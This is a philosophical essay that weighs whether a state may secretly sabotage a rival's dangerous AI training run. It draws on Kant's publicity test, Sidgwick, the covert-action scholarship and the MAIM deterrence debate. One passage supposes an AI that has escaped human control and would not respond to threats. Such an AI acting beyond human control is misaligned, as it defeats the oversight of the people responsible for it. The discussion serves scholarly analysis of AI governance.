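A's lawyers could write M3 into the file after an operation that A carried out for the reasons in M2. Cases where the two rules require different actions help show which one A was following. If B's project were ahead of A's but well below the danger threshold, A would disable it under M2 but not under M3. If an ally's project crossed the threshold but didn't threaten A's lead, M3 would apply and M2 would not. A government that would sabotage the safe rival and spare the dangerous ally is acting on M2, whatever its lawyers wrote. An official who applies M3 faithfully might still be privately delighted that B has fallen behind, but that doesn't count against the rule, because people's actual motives need not survive disclosure.

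A reasonable guideline is to include in the rule everything A would cite to justify the operation and leave out whatever would matter only to someone trying to escape it. The route then drops out of M1, because it is not a reason for disabling the run. M4 has to include the kind of danger, the standard of evidence and the approval, because A would surely cite them if asked why it acted. Some details need rewording. If A acts this week because the run ends on Friday, its reason is that waiting would be too late, and the rule can include that reason without the date. This guideline is not Kant's and would leave some disputes open, but it explains why M1 and M4 are so little use, since M1 is full of details that don't justify the operation and M4 omits details that might.

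### Resistance with and without good grounds

In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), Luban revises the test so that self-defeat counts against a maxim only when the resistance rests at least partly on moral grounds. This version can work without settling how general the maxim should be. The gang would leave the warehouse to avoid punishment, which is not a moral ground, so the officer's rule is acceptable even with the date in it. M1 would no longer fail automatically either, because A would have to ask why B would resist.

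Suppose A announces M2, its rule about rivals that might overtake it. B's engineers would guard their project better, as anyone may do to keep out intruders. B's citizens might want the medicines or tax revenue that the model could bring. B's government would object to letting a competitor decide what B may build. These are respectable grounds, and the precautions based on them could be enough to stop A. A could reasonably discount any rush to finish that skipped safety tests, since it would endanger everyone. Some of B's leaders may resist only because they hope to dominate A, much like the gang. But Luban requires only that the grounds for resistance be partly moral, and many of B's are. So if B's resistance would defeat M2, the rule fails the repaired test too.

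M3 does better because B's engineers, as potential victims, have little moral ground for defending a project that would probably escape everyone's control. B could still accept the threshold but deny that A is entitled to enforce it, or argue that A has misread the evidence. Both objections would be much weaker if people whom B had reason to trust reviewed the evidence and approved the operation. If only A's own intelligence officials approved it, B would have almost as much ground for resisting M3 as for resisting M2.

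The phrase "at least partly" is too broad, though, because almost everyone who resists has some good ground for it. Members of the gang may want to stay out of prison because they have children to raise. Read strictly, the repaired test would then rule out the police raid, so Luban presumably needs to weigh the good grounds against the bad ones. But to do that, officials must already have a view about who is in the right, which the test was supposed to help them find out. The test still helps organize the question, because officials who use it have to list B's reasons and answer them instead of dismissing B's resistance on the ground that every target resists.

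### Openness about the rules for secrecy

Skerker (2018), in *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, explains how Luban sorts secrets into levels. John Smith's identity as an undercover officer is a first-order secret. The police's use of undercover officers would be a second-order secret if they hid it, but they can reveal it without exposing Smith. Luban concludes that they may keep Smith's identity secret because the practice could survive publicity. Being open about the rules while keeping particular secrets is second-order publicity.

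*Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) describes how the political theorist Dennis Thompson responds to a dilemma. Citizens need to know about policies to hold officials accountable, but some policies fail if citizens know about them. Thompson looks for ways to keep some of both the policy and the accountability. Officials can keep a secret for a limited time and let the public judge it afterwards. Because even temporary secrecy weakens accountability, he adds that citizens and their representatives should be able to debate beforehand whether to allow it.

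Thompson also requires that a secret promote democratic discussion of a policy's merits. A's sabotage probably could not meet this condition. Secrecy about the route into B's project protects the operation but does not improve debate in A. A defender of M3 could reply that secrecy allows the policy to exist and that later disclosure gives people something to discuss, but this interprets the condition very loosely.

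Thompson also concedes that second-order publicity is not enough when the controversial part of a policy is specific to one case, officials can't reveal it without ruining the policy, and the effects are irreversible. A's operation fits this description closely. Even if A's citizens agreed on every word of M3, there would still be a dispute about whether B's run had crossed the threshold, which A can't discuss in public beforehand. The damage is only partly reversible, because B can train the model again but can't recover the lost months. If B finds out and retaliates, A can't undo that either.

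Thompson's other limit is that even a general discussion would defeat some policies. Skerker agrees, and so rejects Luban's view that a program's existence must always be able to survive publicity. He thinks officials may hide a whole program if it protects people's security proportionately and respects their rights, and if revealing its existence would endanger agents or ruin the operation. He expects such cases to be rare. He would even let a government conceal the threat assessment behind a program if publishing it would expose a source. A would probably rely on this exception, since its evidence about B's run is likely to come from inside B's project. Luban objects that secrecy at this level gives officials unchecked power. Skerker answers that outside oversight is a practical safeguard against corruption, and that a program without it can still be legitimate. His answer may work for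 a well-run program, but nobody outside A's program could tell whether it was well run.

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann make a related distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow if citizens know that officials are withholding something, and deep if they don't know even that. Citizens can challenge a shallow secret and demand disclosure, but a deep one leaves them at the mercy of the officials who keep it. If A published M3, individual operations would be shallow secrets, or nearly so, because people in both countries could ask about any run that failed mysteriously. If A acted on M2 without ever announcing it, people would have no reason to ask.

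Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they find out. He thinks deep secrecy can sometimes be useful but is very hard to justify, partly because the usual argument for it is that the policy could not survive even a general public discussion. A Kantian would consider the policy wrong for that same reason.

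Second-order publicity still leaves the problem of how specific the rule must be. A government could publish M4, point out that its rule about secrecy is now public, and go on doing whatever it liked. A published rule should at least be specific enough that A's citizens could name an imaginable operation that it forbids, a standard M3 meets but M4 does not.

### Sidgwick's defense of secret morality

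In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected the idea that right action must withstand publicity, arguing that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Utilitarians judge acts by how much happiness they produce, and publicity can change how much an act produces. By the same reasoning, Sidgwick held that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret", because ordinary people might misunderstand it or use it as an excuse. Luban calls this position "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

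Sidgwick explains the reasoning by comparing celibacy with lying. If everybody were celibate or everybody lied, the result would be terrible. But society can openly permit celibacy, because most people will want to marry anyway. It can't openly permit lying in the same way, because people refrain from lying partly because they believe it is wrong, and that belief would fade if everyone accepted exceptions. A useful lie may therefore be right only if few people know that such lies are permissible.

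Sidgwick's argument, though not about states, suggests a fairly strong case for A. Suppose that sabotaging B's run would prevent a disaster. If A admitted it, other governments would conclude that such operations are acceptable and carry out many that were unnecessary or reckless. The world might be better off if A acted once and never told anyone, while every government, including A's, publicly condemned sabotage. On this view, M3 is a mistake because publishing it would weaken a useful taboo.

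Sidgwick himself has a good reply to this. He grants that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to lie, because there would be no reason to expect them to act differently. The intelligence chiefs of A and B are in much the same position. Both have capable hackers and classified forecasts, and both are probably confident of their own judgment. If A's chief can work out that one secret exception would be for the best, B's chief can too, without hearing about A's operation. So keeping the doctrine secret from the public does not stop it from spreading among the people most able to act on it.

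The argument also depends on how well A can keep the secret. Stuxnet and Fast16 both eventually became public. If A's operation does too, other states will learn that A considers sabotage acceptable and that its public condemnation was a lie.

Sidgwick's view still has defenders. Duncan MacIntosh's *Logically Private Laws* (2018) argues that some laws could be good only while they are secret, because the public would misguidedly repeal them and wrongdoers would evade them. He would allow such laws in two situations. In the first, which he calls universal justice, one arrangement is best for everyone, but some people are too ignorant or weak-willed to keep to it. In the second, absolute war, no arrangement is best for everyone, so each side may defend itself by secret laws. A would have to decide which situation it is in. If it says that stopping the run is good for B too, it is putting its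 own opinion of B's interests above B's opinion. If it says that the two states are at odds, then B may also defend itself by secret laws.

MacIntosh expects elected overseers to prevent abuse without telling the public what they are doing. They might catch an official who misapplies a secret law, but A's overseers answer to A's voters, so they are badly placed to notice that A has misjudged what is good for B.

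In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker defends the opposite requirement, that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for public acceptance and for justifying one's behavior to others. He is answering Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who side with Sidgwick but accept that transparency is best in most circumstances. Hooker also points out that if every act is judged by its results, blame and punishment must be too. Oddly, it could then be right for an officer in A's service to sabotage B's model and also right for others to punish the officer for it. Even an officer who accepts Sidgwick's theory would therefore get no protection from it if the operation became public.

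Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* describes a version of publicity aimed at officials who think like Sidgwick. It forbids them to hide the moral theory behind their policies, for instance by presenting a utilitarian calculation in the language of some other theory. A's government would break this rule if it talked publicly about self-defense when its real argument was that the world's gain outweighed B's loss.

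The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that even Sidgwick's doctrine could pass Kant's test if it were worded generally enough. Utilitarians could announce that any means are appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal, which is M4 with happiness in place of security. This maxim may well pass, because it does not mention secrecy and an ideal public might find utilitarianism at least plausible.

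### Whose judgment counts

Sidgwick worries about real people, who may misunderstand a complicated rule or abuse it. Kant's ideal public would do neither, so its conclusion about a rule like M3 is harder to know. Real people are easier to consult, but A's citizens, B's citizens and the rest of the world would probably give different answers.

Thompson and Gutmann ask what a democracy owes its own members, so for them the natural audience is A's citizens. Pozen remarks that a government has less of a duty to inform foreigners than citizens, even when the secret affects the foreigners more. That seems right about information, since few people would say that A must send B its files. But it does not follow that foreigners' objections count for less in judging whether A's rule is just. M2 and M3 are rules about what A may do to other states, so the approval of A's citizens can't replace B's.

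B's citizens can't have a veto either. Many may be proud of their AI industry, or know only what their government tells them, so they might reject any rule that restrained the industry, however dangerous the project was.

Skerker asks whether everyone affected by what a security service does, including people in other countries, would have rational grounds to accept it. States with no chance of leading in AI are an especially useful test case. They would gain little from M2, which mostly determines which great power stays ahead, and they could suffer if sabotage led to a wider conflict. They would have more reason to accept M3, because a model that nobody controls could harm them too.

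Skerker expects ideal and real people to agree about most rules of this kind, since people everywhere want to be physically safe. That is plausible for a rule against firing on civilians, but less so for a danger threshold in AI. People who care equally about staying alive can disagree about how likely a model is to kill them, and about how much risk its benefits are worth. Clearer thinking might narrow the disagreement, but there is little experience to settle it. So A could not assume that everyone affected would accept its preferred threshold.

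Skerker also suggests a check that A's citizens could make without imagining an ideal public. They should object if their security services do things abroad that they would not tolerate from a foreign service. The check compares kinds of operation, however sophisticated, so a state that intercepts foreigners' email can't complain if a poorer state steams open its citizens' letters. To apply this check to M3, A's citizens would imagine that one of their own companies had crossed the threshold, and that B's operatives secretly ruined its model after a panel approved the operation, which B disclosed a year later. If A's citizens would call that an act of aggression, they do not really accept M3.

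## What secrecy is supposed to gain

Intelligence officers would probably defend the secrecy of A's operation on practical grounds. They would say it keeps B from repairing the damage, protects people and methods that A will need again, lets both governments avoid a fight, spares lives and saves time. All five arguments have some merit. But each supports hiding only particular things for a particular time, and a government could accept all five and still have little reason to hide its policy on foreign AI projects or the grounds for that policy.

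### Damage that looks like an accident

As long as B's engineers don't know that anyone interfered, they may spend months redesigning a model that had nothing wrong with it. A therefore has good reason to hide that the operation happened, as well as when and how. That reason mostly disappears once B finds the cause or trains a replacement.

For this to work, B needs some other explanation. Joseph and Malis (2025) analyze a government whose audience would punish it for acting covertly. When covert action rarely comes to light, a lack of evidence doesn't reassure the audience. If events turn out well for a government that seems to have done nothing, the audience infers that it acted in secret and punishes it as if there were proof. The government therefore needs a cover story. Joseph and Malis illustrate this with the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala.

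Sabotage of a training run can pass for an ordinary failure, since runs often produce disappointing results without it. B might blame one failure on bad luck, but is unlikely to do so after three in a row, each just before it would have overtaken A.

If A announced a policy of sabotage, B would sooner stop believing that its failures were accidents. This is the best operational reason for A to hide the policy too, but it is not a very strong one. B already knows that A has capable hackers and a motive, so its security staff will suspect A anyway. Suspecting A also won't help them find the fault, and they may waste time looking for tampering after a real accident. A would lose some advantage by publishing its policy, but much less than by revealing how it gets into B's systems.

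### Sources that A will need again

If A explained how it got in, B would close the route and other states would check for the same weakness. An engineer A had recruited might go to prison. Exposing one operation can also expose others. De Buchet (2025) mentions in *Crisis of Secrecy* that Russian military intelligence gave its operatives consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade, so anyone who identified one operative could look for the rest among nearby passport numbers.

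This argument can support hiding the means for as long as A uses the route or the engineer is in danger, which may be a very long time. It supports hiding A's authorship only if naming A would point to the source, for instance because no other state had anyone inside the project. It also supports withholding evidence against B's run that would expose the engineer, as Skerker allows. It doesn't support hiding the policy, because publishing a danger threshold doesn't identify anyone.

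Bellaby (2019) gives a moral version of this practical argument in *Too Many Secrets?*. He argues that secret intelligence is valuable because it protects people from threats, and that it would be much weaker if agencies could not hide their tactics and what they learn. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether an intelligence secret helps democratic debate, as Thompson's condition would require. The main harm he sees in secrecy is the loss of autonomy. People who lack the relevant facts can't decide for themselves what to do, and in effect act on the will of whoever is withholding the facts. B's engineers, who are replacing good chips, are a clear example.

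Fabre defends the deception itself, disagreeing with Kant, who called espionage an "infernal art". In one of her cases, an agent hides his identity and befriends guerrilla fighters to learn about a coming attack. Fabre argues that the fighters have forfeited their right not to be deceived because they threaten other people's fundamental rights. Her argument would support A in hiding both its authorship and its means, but only from people who pose such a threat. B's engineers have attacked nobody, and most probably think they are building something useful, so A would still have to show that their project threatens fundamental rights. Fabre also rules out spying for purely economic gain, so her argument doesn't support A if A's real aim is to protect its companies' lead.

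Protecting a source can also cost other people's lives. In Fabre's account of the Second World War, the British let the German navy sink a number of Allied ships, killing thousands of sailors, because saving the ships would have revealed that Britain had broken the Enigma code. Christie objects that the British used these men as part of their plan. Fabre replies that the plan depended on the Germans continuing to trust their code, not on anyone dying. A could face a smaller version of this choice if its agent noticed that B had released a model with a flaw that would soon hurt people. A warning might reveal the agent, so protecting the agent would be a reason to let strangers come to harm.

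### Sparing both governments a public quarrel

During the Korean War, an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel secretly took part in air combat and anti-aircraft defense. American intelligence soon found out, but Washington kept quiet. The political scientist Austin Carson tries to explain this kind of silence in *Secret Wars* (2018), which several scholars review in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020).

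Carson argues that both sides wanted to keep the war small. An open intervention can set off public demands for retaliation that leaders find hard to resist. If the intervention is covert, they are freer not to retaliate, and the rival's leaders can also take the secrecy as a sign that the intervener wants to limit the conflict. Carson tested this on interventions in the Spanish Civil War and the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. By his own assessment, the desire to control escalation explained both what leaders decided and how they decided it in 12 of 16 interventions.

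If Carson is right, A has a reason not to acknowledge its role publicly while a crisis could still escalate. But the secret must be kept mostly from the two countries' publics. In Carson's cases the rival government usually knew, and part of the benefit depended on that. This conflicts with the hope that B will blame an accident, because A can't signal restraint to leaders who don't know it acted. The two arguments could apply one after the other, if A hides the operation until B discovers it and then relies on B's government to keep quiet. A could then also tell B's leaders privately why it acted and what would make it stop, which would probably make the signal of restraint clearer. So Carson's evidence gives A no reason to hide its reasons from B's government, though it may give A a reason to keep them from the public.

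A published policy would make silence harder, because B's hawks would blame A whenever a training run failed, but silence might still be possible. Carson found governments that refused to acknowledge interventions even after wide press coverage, as with American aid to the Afghan rebels in the 1980s. He thinks such coverage weakens the restraining effect but doesn't remove it.

One of his reviewers, John Schuessler, points out that the theory needs a major war to be so destructive that every great power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they all worry about it. He suspects that great powers fought these wars in secret largely because the stakes were moderate and they could accept losing. He would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. If A believes that B's model would let B dominate the world, the AI race looks much more like Taiwan than like Spain in 1936.

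Jessica Weeks thinks secrecy is riskier for elected leaders than Carson allows. They may look weak because voters can't see them acting, and if the operation leaks, they may appear to have evaded the legislature. She finds only one large covert intervention by a democracy in the book that had no overt intervention alongside it, the American one in Afghanistan. Carson concedes that appearing inactive is a drawback.

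In *Article Review 76*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke (2017) finds that in most American attempts to overthrow governments during the Cold War, leaders chose covert methods because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. She doubts that fear of escalation was the usual motive, though she agrees that it kept Washington from openly attacking the Soviet bloc.

### Fewer casualties than a missile

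Corrupting B's data avoids the direct deaths that a missile strike on its data center might cause among the night staff. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Covert Operations, Now More Than Ever* (2000) argues more generally that measures short of violence can deal with most foreign problems, even when ordinary diplomacy has failed, and that superior technology can lead policymakers to overlook cheaper and less visible tools.

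That is a good argument against using missiles, but a weak one for secrecy. A could ruin B's training run by a gentler method and tell B the next morning. Secrecy is necessary only if the gentler method depends on surprise, and even then A needs to hide the method only until the damage is done, which might take hours or a few weeks.

The comparison also assumes that A would otherwise have fired the missile. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, argues that secrecy can reduce the expected downsides of an operation so much that leaders go ahead with one they would never have attempted openly. In those cases, leaders would otherwise have left the target alone, so secrecy led to more harm. A's officials should therefore ask what they would have done about B's run if they had known everyone would find out.

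Quiet methods can also shift harm onto someone else. Fabre describes how the Allies used spy networks to send Germany false reports about where its rockets were landing. The Germans shortened their range, which spared people in central London and killed people in South London. She thinks this needed more justification than the silence about Enigma, because the Allies contributed to these deaths rather than merely allowing them. Something similar could happen if the data A corrupted also went into software that B's hospitals use.

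### No time for a debate

Suppose A learns on Monday that B's training run will finish on Friday. A's legislature can hardly debate whether to sabotage it in four days, and B would read about the debate. This is a fair reason to keep the decision secret until Friday, but A would need another reason to stay silent after that.

The argument about speed applies even less to the policy. A's legislature could have discussed years earlier which projects were too dangerous and who should decide about them, just as legislatures write emergency laws before an emergency. Officials may answer that no law can foresee every danger, but that is an argument about necessity, not speed.

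Urgency has tended to push governments to act openly. O'Rourke found that successful covert missions take time, because the intervening state needs good intelligence and contacts inside the target country. She counts six open American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, and argues that in each, policymakers thought fast-moving events required a quick response. Sabotaging a training run probably takes time too. If A's operatives can ruin B's run by Friday, they most likely got into the project months ago, so A has had months to settle who would approve an operation and by what rule.

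### Hiding a breach of the rules

Officials have sometimes had another reason for secrecy that they would be less willing to admit publicly. In *The United Nations and the Accidental Rise of Covert Intervention*, Poznansky (2020) argues that the United States often acted covertly so that nobody would see it breaking the rule against intervening in other states' domestic affairs. The UN Charter of 1945 gave this rule a firm basis in treaty law, and the charter of the Organization of American States later extended it to political and economic interference.

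Before the Charter, Washington intervened openly. By one count that Poznansky cites, it did so with military force at least 35 times in Latin America between the end of the Spanish-American War and the mid-1930s. During the Cold War, it attempted regime change there openly three times and covertly 18 times. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the first count covers military interventions and the second covers attempts at regime change. Much else also changed after 1945, including the rise of a nuclear-armed Soviet Union and the creation of the CIA.

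In February 1960, Admiral Arleigh Burke wrote that the United States could seize Cuba by force, but that doing so would prove it broke treaties whenever its interests required. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that "if we admit involvement, we admit action taken in violation" of the charters of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The United States instead tried to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Poznansky concludes that officials feared other states would stop trusting American commitments and would see the United States as hypocritical.

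The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an awkward case for this theory because the United States invaded openly without Security Council authorization (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). Poznansky accepts that Iraq shows the limits of the restraint. He adds that President Obama later turned to covert action in Syria to get around legal restrictions.

Unlike the five operational arguments, the wish to hide a breach is a motive for concealing the policy and the reasons for it as well as the operation. If A doesn't expect anyone to accept its legal case, publishing its rule would amount to a confession. But hiding the rule for this purpose doesn't make the operation more effective. B's run fails whether or not the rule is public, and A gains only protection from judgment. Kant designed his test to catch something close to this kind of secrecy.

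Schuessler, reviewing Carson, raises a more respectable version of the argument. He asks whether hypocrisy might be better than candor when candor would mean openly breaking norms worth keeping. This is close to the argument for A that Sidgwick's view suggested, and it is the most serious argument for hiding the policy itself. But it depends on the policy staying secret, and the record of covert action gives little reason to expect that.

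### Sixty-four secret attempts

O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She considered an attempt successful if forces backed by the United States took power.

| Type of attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| All covert | 64 | 25 | 39% |
| Covert aid to armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
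| Covert support for a coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Covert influence on an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |

The gap in success rates between overt and covert attempts is less reliable than it looks. If one more overt attempt had failed, the overt rate would have been 50 percent. Washington also used open force only when it expected to win quickly, so those attempts had better prospects. The high success rate in elections may also overstate the effect of covert action. O'Rourke thinks many of the winning parties, which already led in the polls, would have won without help.

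The figures on secrecy are a bigger problem for A. In over 70 percent of the interventions, somebody publicly accused Washington of meddling at the time. When an attempt failed, American officials had to keep dealing with a government that knew they had tried to remove it, and a military dispute between the two countries became more likely. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) reports that countries that survived an attempt were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing afterwards. This may be partly because Washington chose countries that were already unstable and hostile.

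O'Rourke told the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she required at least three primary sources for each case on her list and probably missed some cases. The best-kept secrets are presumably among them, so the true rate of exposure may be lower than her data suggest. Success is also hard to define. Cormac et al. (2021) argue that it is partly a social construct and that people judge covert actions by competing standards. O'Rourke's standard, whether the government changed hands, is at least easy to check.

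Sabotaging a training run differs from a coup in ways that help A. It needs no local politician to take over afterwards, and a delay of some months may be enough. It also needs few people, whereas O'Rourke found that covert attempts at regime change often failed because an operation big enough to topple a strong government was too big to hide. An AI model that performs badly also arouses much less suspicion than a coup.

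Other differences work against A. American covert operations did best against weak states, democracies and allies, and much worse against powerful adversaries. A state about to lead the world in AI is unlikely to be weak. Replacing a government is also meant to change what a country wants, whereas ruining a model leaves B's goals unchanged. O'Rourke's percentages therefore can't predict how often sabotage would succeed. Her data are more useful as a warning about planners, who often wrongly expected their failures to stay hidden.

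### An option that looks cheap

A simple calculation shows why leaders keep choosing covert action anyway. Suppose A's government values success at 100 points and would lose 70 points by acting openly or 20 by acting covertly. O'Rourke found success rates of 67 percent for open operations and 39 percent for covert ones. At those rates, an open operation has an expected value of minus 3, so A would not act openly. A covert one has an expected value of 19, so A goes ahead, although it will probably fail. But if there is also a 70 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would subtract 40 points, the expected value falls by 28 to minus 9, and the covert operation is no longer worthwhile. The point values are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on officials being honest with themselves about exposure.

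O'Rourke thinks American leaders reasoned roughly this way, except that they underestimated the chance of exposure. They knew that covert operations often failed and concluded that they might as well try. President Obama covertly armed Syrian rebels even though he was openly skeptical of such programs and intelligence analysts had briefed him on their poor record. Covert action also let leaders act against a threat without committing troops, and most of the harm and risk fell on the foreigners who did the fighting.

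Once an operation has begun, it is hard to stop. O'Rourke cites the observation by Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, that the burden of proof then moves to those who oppose it. The Modern War Institute's *The Appeal of Covert Action* adds that leaders tend to stick with a covert operation even when it seems to be failing, because secrecy may still shield them from the consequences. If A has ruined one of B's runs and still has access to the project, A will be strongly tempted to ruin the next run too, whether or not that run is dangerous.

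Secrecy may also make planning worse. O'Rourke found that overt operations generally had better supervision and more thorough contingency plans. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, likewise argues that the way US agencies organized their joint planning helps explain why covert regime change kept failing.

### Why agencies ask for too much secrecy

Bellaby, who defends intelligence secrecy, also explains why agencies exaggerate the need for it. People who work in a closed group come to think outsiders matter less, and they treat criticism from a colleague as disloyalty. With nobody outside to correct them, they slowly lose their sense of what is normal. Security work also feels like a permanent emergency, and when officials weigh a better informed public against the nation's safety, they nearly always choose safety. Bellaby thinks these pressures, which can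 affect good people too, are why the publicity test restrains agencies so little.

A's officials could easily make this mistake because they have a good reason to hide their route into B's project. The route, the agent, the legal opinion and the policy probably all sit in the same classified file, and it is easier to keep the whole file secret than to decide whether each page needs to be.

Bellaby applies five conditions from the ethics of war to keeping secrets: just cause, legitimate authority, last resort, proportionality and discrimination. Under last resort, the agency has to convince an independent authority that it must withhold a piece of information. Outsiders don't have to show why they should get it, which is fair because they often don't know what to ask for. A's officials could probably defend hiding the route for years, and hiding their authorship while a crisis lasted. They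 would have much more trouble explaining how publishing the danger threshold or the legal argument would cause harm.

Under his principle of discrimination, Bellaby holds that agencies should seek out people who were unknowingly involved in an operation and tell them. He is mainly concerned with an agency's duties to its own political community, so he might not extend this to foreigners. But B's engineers were the people most affected, and some may have lost their jobs over a failure that A caused. Once B has trained a new model, and A no longer needs the route and has no agent to protect, A has little operational reason not to tell them. A might still fear a public quarrel, but it could begin by telling B's government in private.

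## Secret attacks under an openly declared policy

The practical arguments for secrecy all assume that A wants to stop a training run that B has already started. If A wants B never to start one, A has a reason to talk about sabotage publicly, even if it keeps every operation secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival powers to clarify the ladder of escalation from espionage to open attack, and they write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". A threat can't deter a government that hasn't heard of it, and a government that understands the ladder is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war. But they also advise states to improve their means of attacking AI projects, and remark that some cyberattacks leave few signs and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". This is hard to reconcile with their call for clarity, because a government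 can't correctly interpret an attack it never notices.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would also have ruined the attacker, without wanting a nuclear war. The comparison is partly fair, but analysts who tell states to expand their arsenals are doing more than describing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say they can't tell whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, concludes it is both.

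Delaney also estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or open attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent.

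### What B learns from a failed run

Suppose a town announces that it will punish speeding, and its police do this by secretly letting the air out of speeders' tires at night. The announcement will make some drivers slow down. But a speeder who finds a flat tire in the morning will probably assume he ran over a nail, and a careful driver who did run over one may blame the police.

A would be in the same position as the police if it published a danger threshold, as in M3, but never disclosed its operations. The published rule needs publicity to work, which seems to count in its favor under Kant's affirmative principle. B can also learn from the rule what A wants. But B can't learn from a failed run what anyone demanded, who demanded it or how to comply.

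The economist Thomas Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that a threat works only if the victim is assured that it can avoid the harm by complying. Deniable sabotage makes that assurance hard to give. If B keeps its next model safely below A's threshold and the training run fails anyway because of faulty chips, B can't tell whether A kept its word, and A can't easily prove that it did. B may then see no point in complying.

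How much B can infer from a failure depends on what it already believes about A. Suppose one large run in five disappoints for ordinary reasons, and B thinks A ruins half of all runs past the threshold. B should then expect six out of ten such runs to disappoint, five of them sabotaged. When a run disappoints, B should be about 83 percent sure that A sabotaged it, even without forensic evidence. If B thinks A ruins one run in twenty, it should be only about 21 percent sure.

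These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a well-known policy can make even an unnoticed attack somewhat informative. The policy can also hurt A, because if A stopped all sabotage but B still believed in the higher rate, B would blame A for accidents with the same 83 percent confidence.

### Coercing and disabling

Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. Coercion works through the victim's choices, so the victim has to anticipate the harm and know how to avoid it. Brute force overcomes the victim's strength regardless of what the victim wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as armies. The same instrument, such as prison, can serve either purpose. A government that uses prison to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by locking up many of them, while one that uses it to deter crime succeeds when it has to lock up only a few.

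By this standard, undetected sabotage is brute force. A attempts coercion by publishing its policy, but each hidden operation merely disables a project. A has to carry out such an operation only when the threat has failed.

Schelling adds that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration from the victim. A can ruin a training run by itself, but it needs B's collaboration to stop B from trying again. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage mostly causes delay because developers can return to the last good version of a model. In war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on more slowly. Abecassis notes that the sample was small, but it suggests that A would have to keep sabotaging B for as long as B kept trying.

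One could argue that disabling a project needs less justification than coercing its owner. A coercer tries to control someone else's decisions, and can use a threat to extract concessions unrelated to the original danger. A saboteur who stops one dangerous run leaves B free to decide everything else for itself.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power.

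That is a good reply if B really is trying to dominate everyone, but A and B would probably disagree about whether B is. Because of this disagreement, disabling B's project generally needs more justification than threatening it. Only a warning gives B a chance to correct A's mistakes, so A needs better evidence to justify a secret operation.

A warning is not always possible. As Schelling remarks, a driver can't use the threat of a collision to make an unmanned vehicle give way. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the same problem for an AI that has escaped human control, since it may not weigh consequences as a government does or change its behavior to avoid punishment. If B had lost control of its model, A could only try to disable the model. A would still owe an explanation to B, though not to the model, and B might well want to help.

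A published rule can make disabling easier to justify, but only if it specifies what conduct will trigger it. A trespasser who climbs an electric fence next to a clear warning sign has less to complain about than one who walks into an unmarked wire, even though both barriers work by force.

### Where the red line is

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states can draw a clear red line for AI. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, and perhaps no single step will seem to justify an attack. In its essay, MIRI adds that a state must be able to see whether its rival has crossed the line.

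Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't effectively threaten to punish violations it can't see, but its inspectors would get in only if the threat worked. Abecassis suggests that the state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as data centers with no clear connection to dangerous AI. That would be much closer to blackmail and much harder to call self-defense.

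Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human help. They expect such a process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence requires precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be. They add that laws often rely on vague terms such as "reasonable".

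These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but not that it gives fair warning. Any government knows that shutting down another country's power grid is a hostile act, whereas training an AI model is a normal commercial activity. People accept the word "reasonable" in a law partly because courts publicly explain what it means, case by case, but no one gives such an explanation after secret sabotage.

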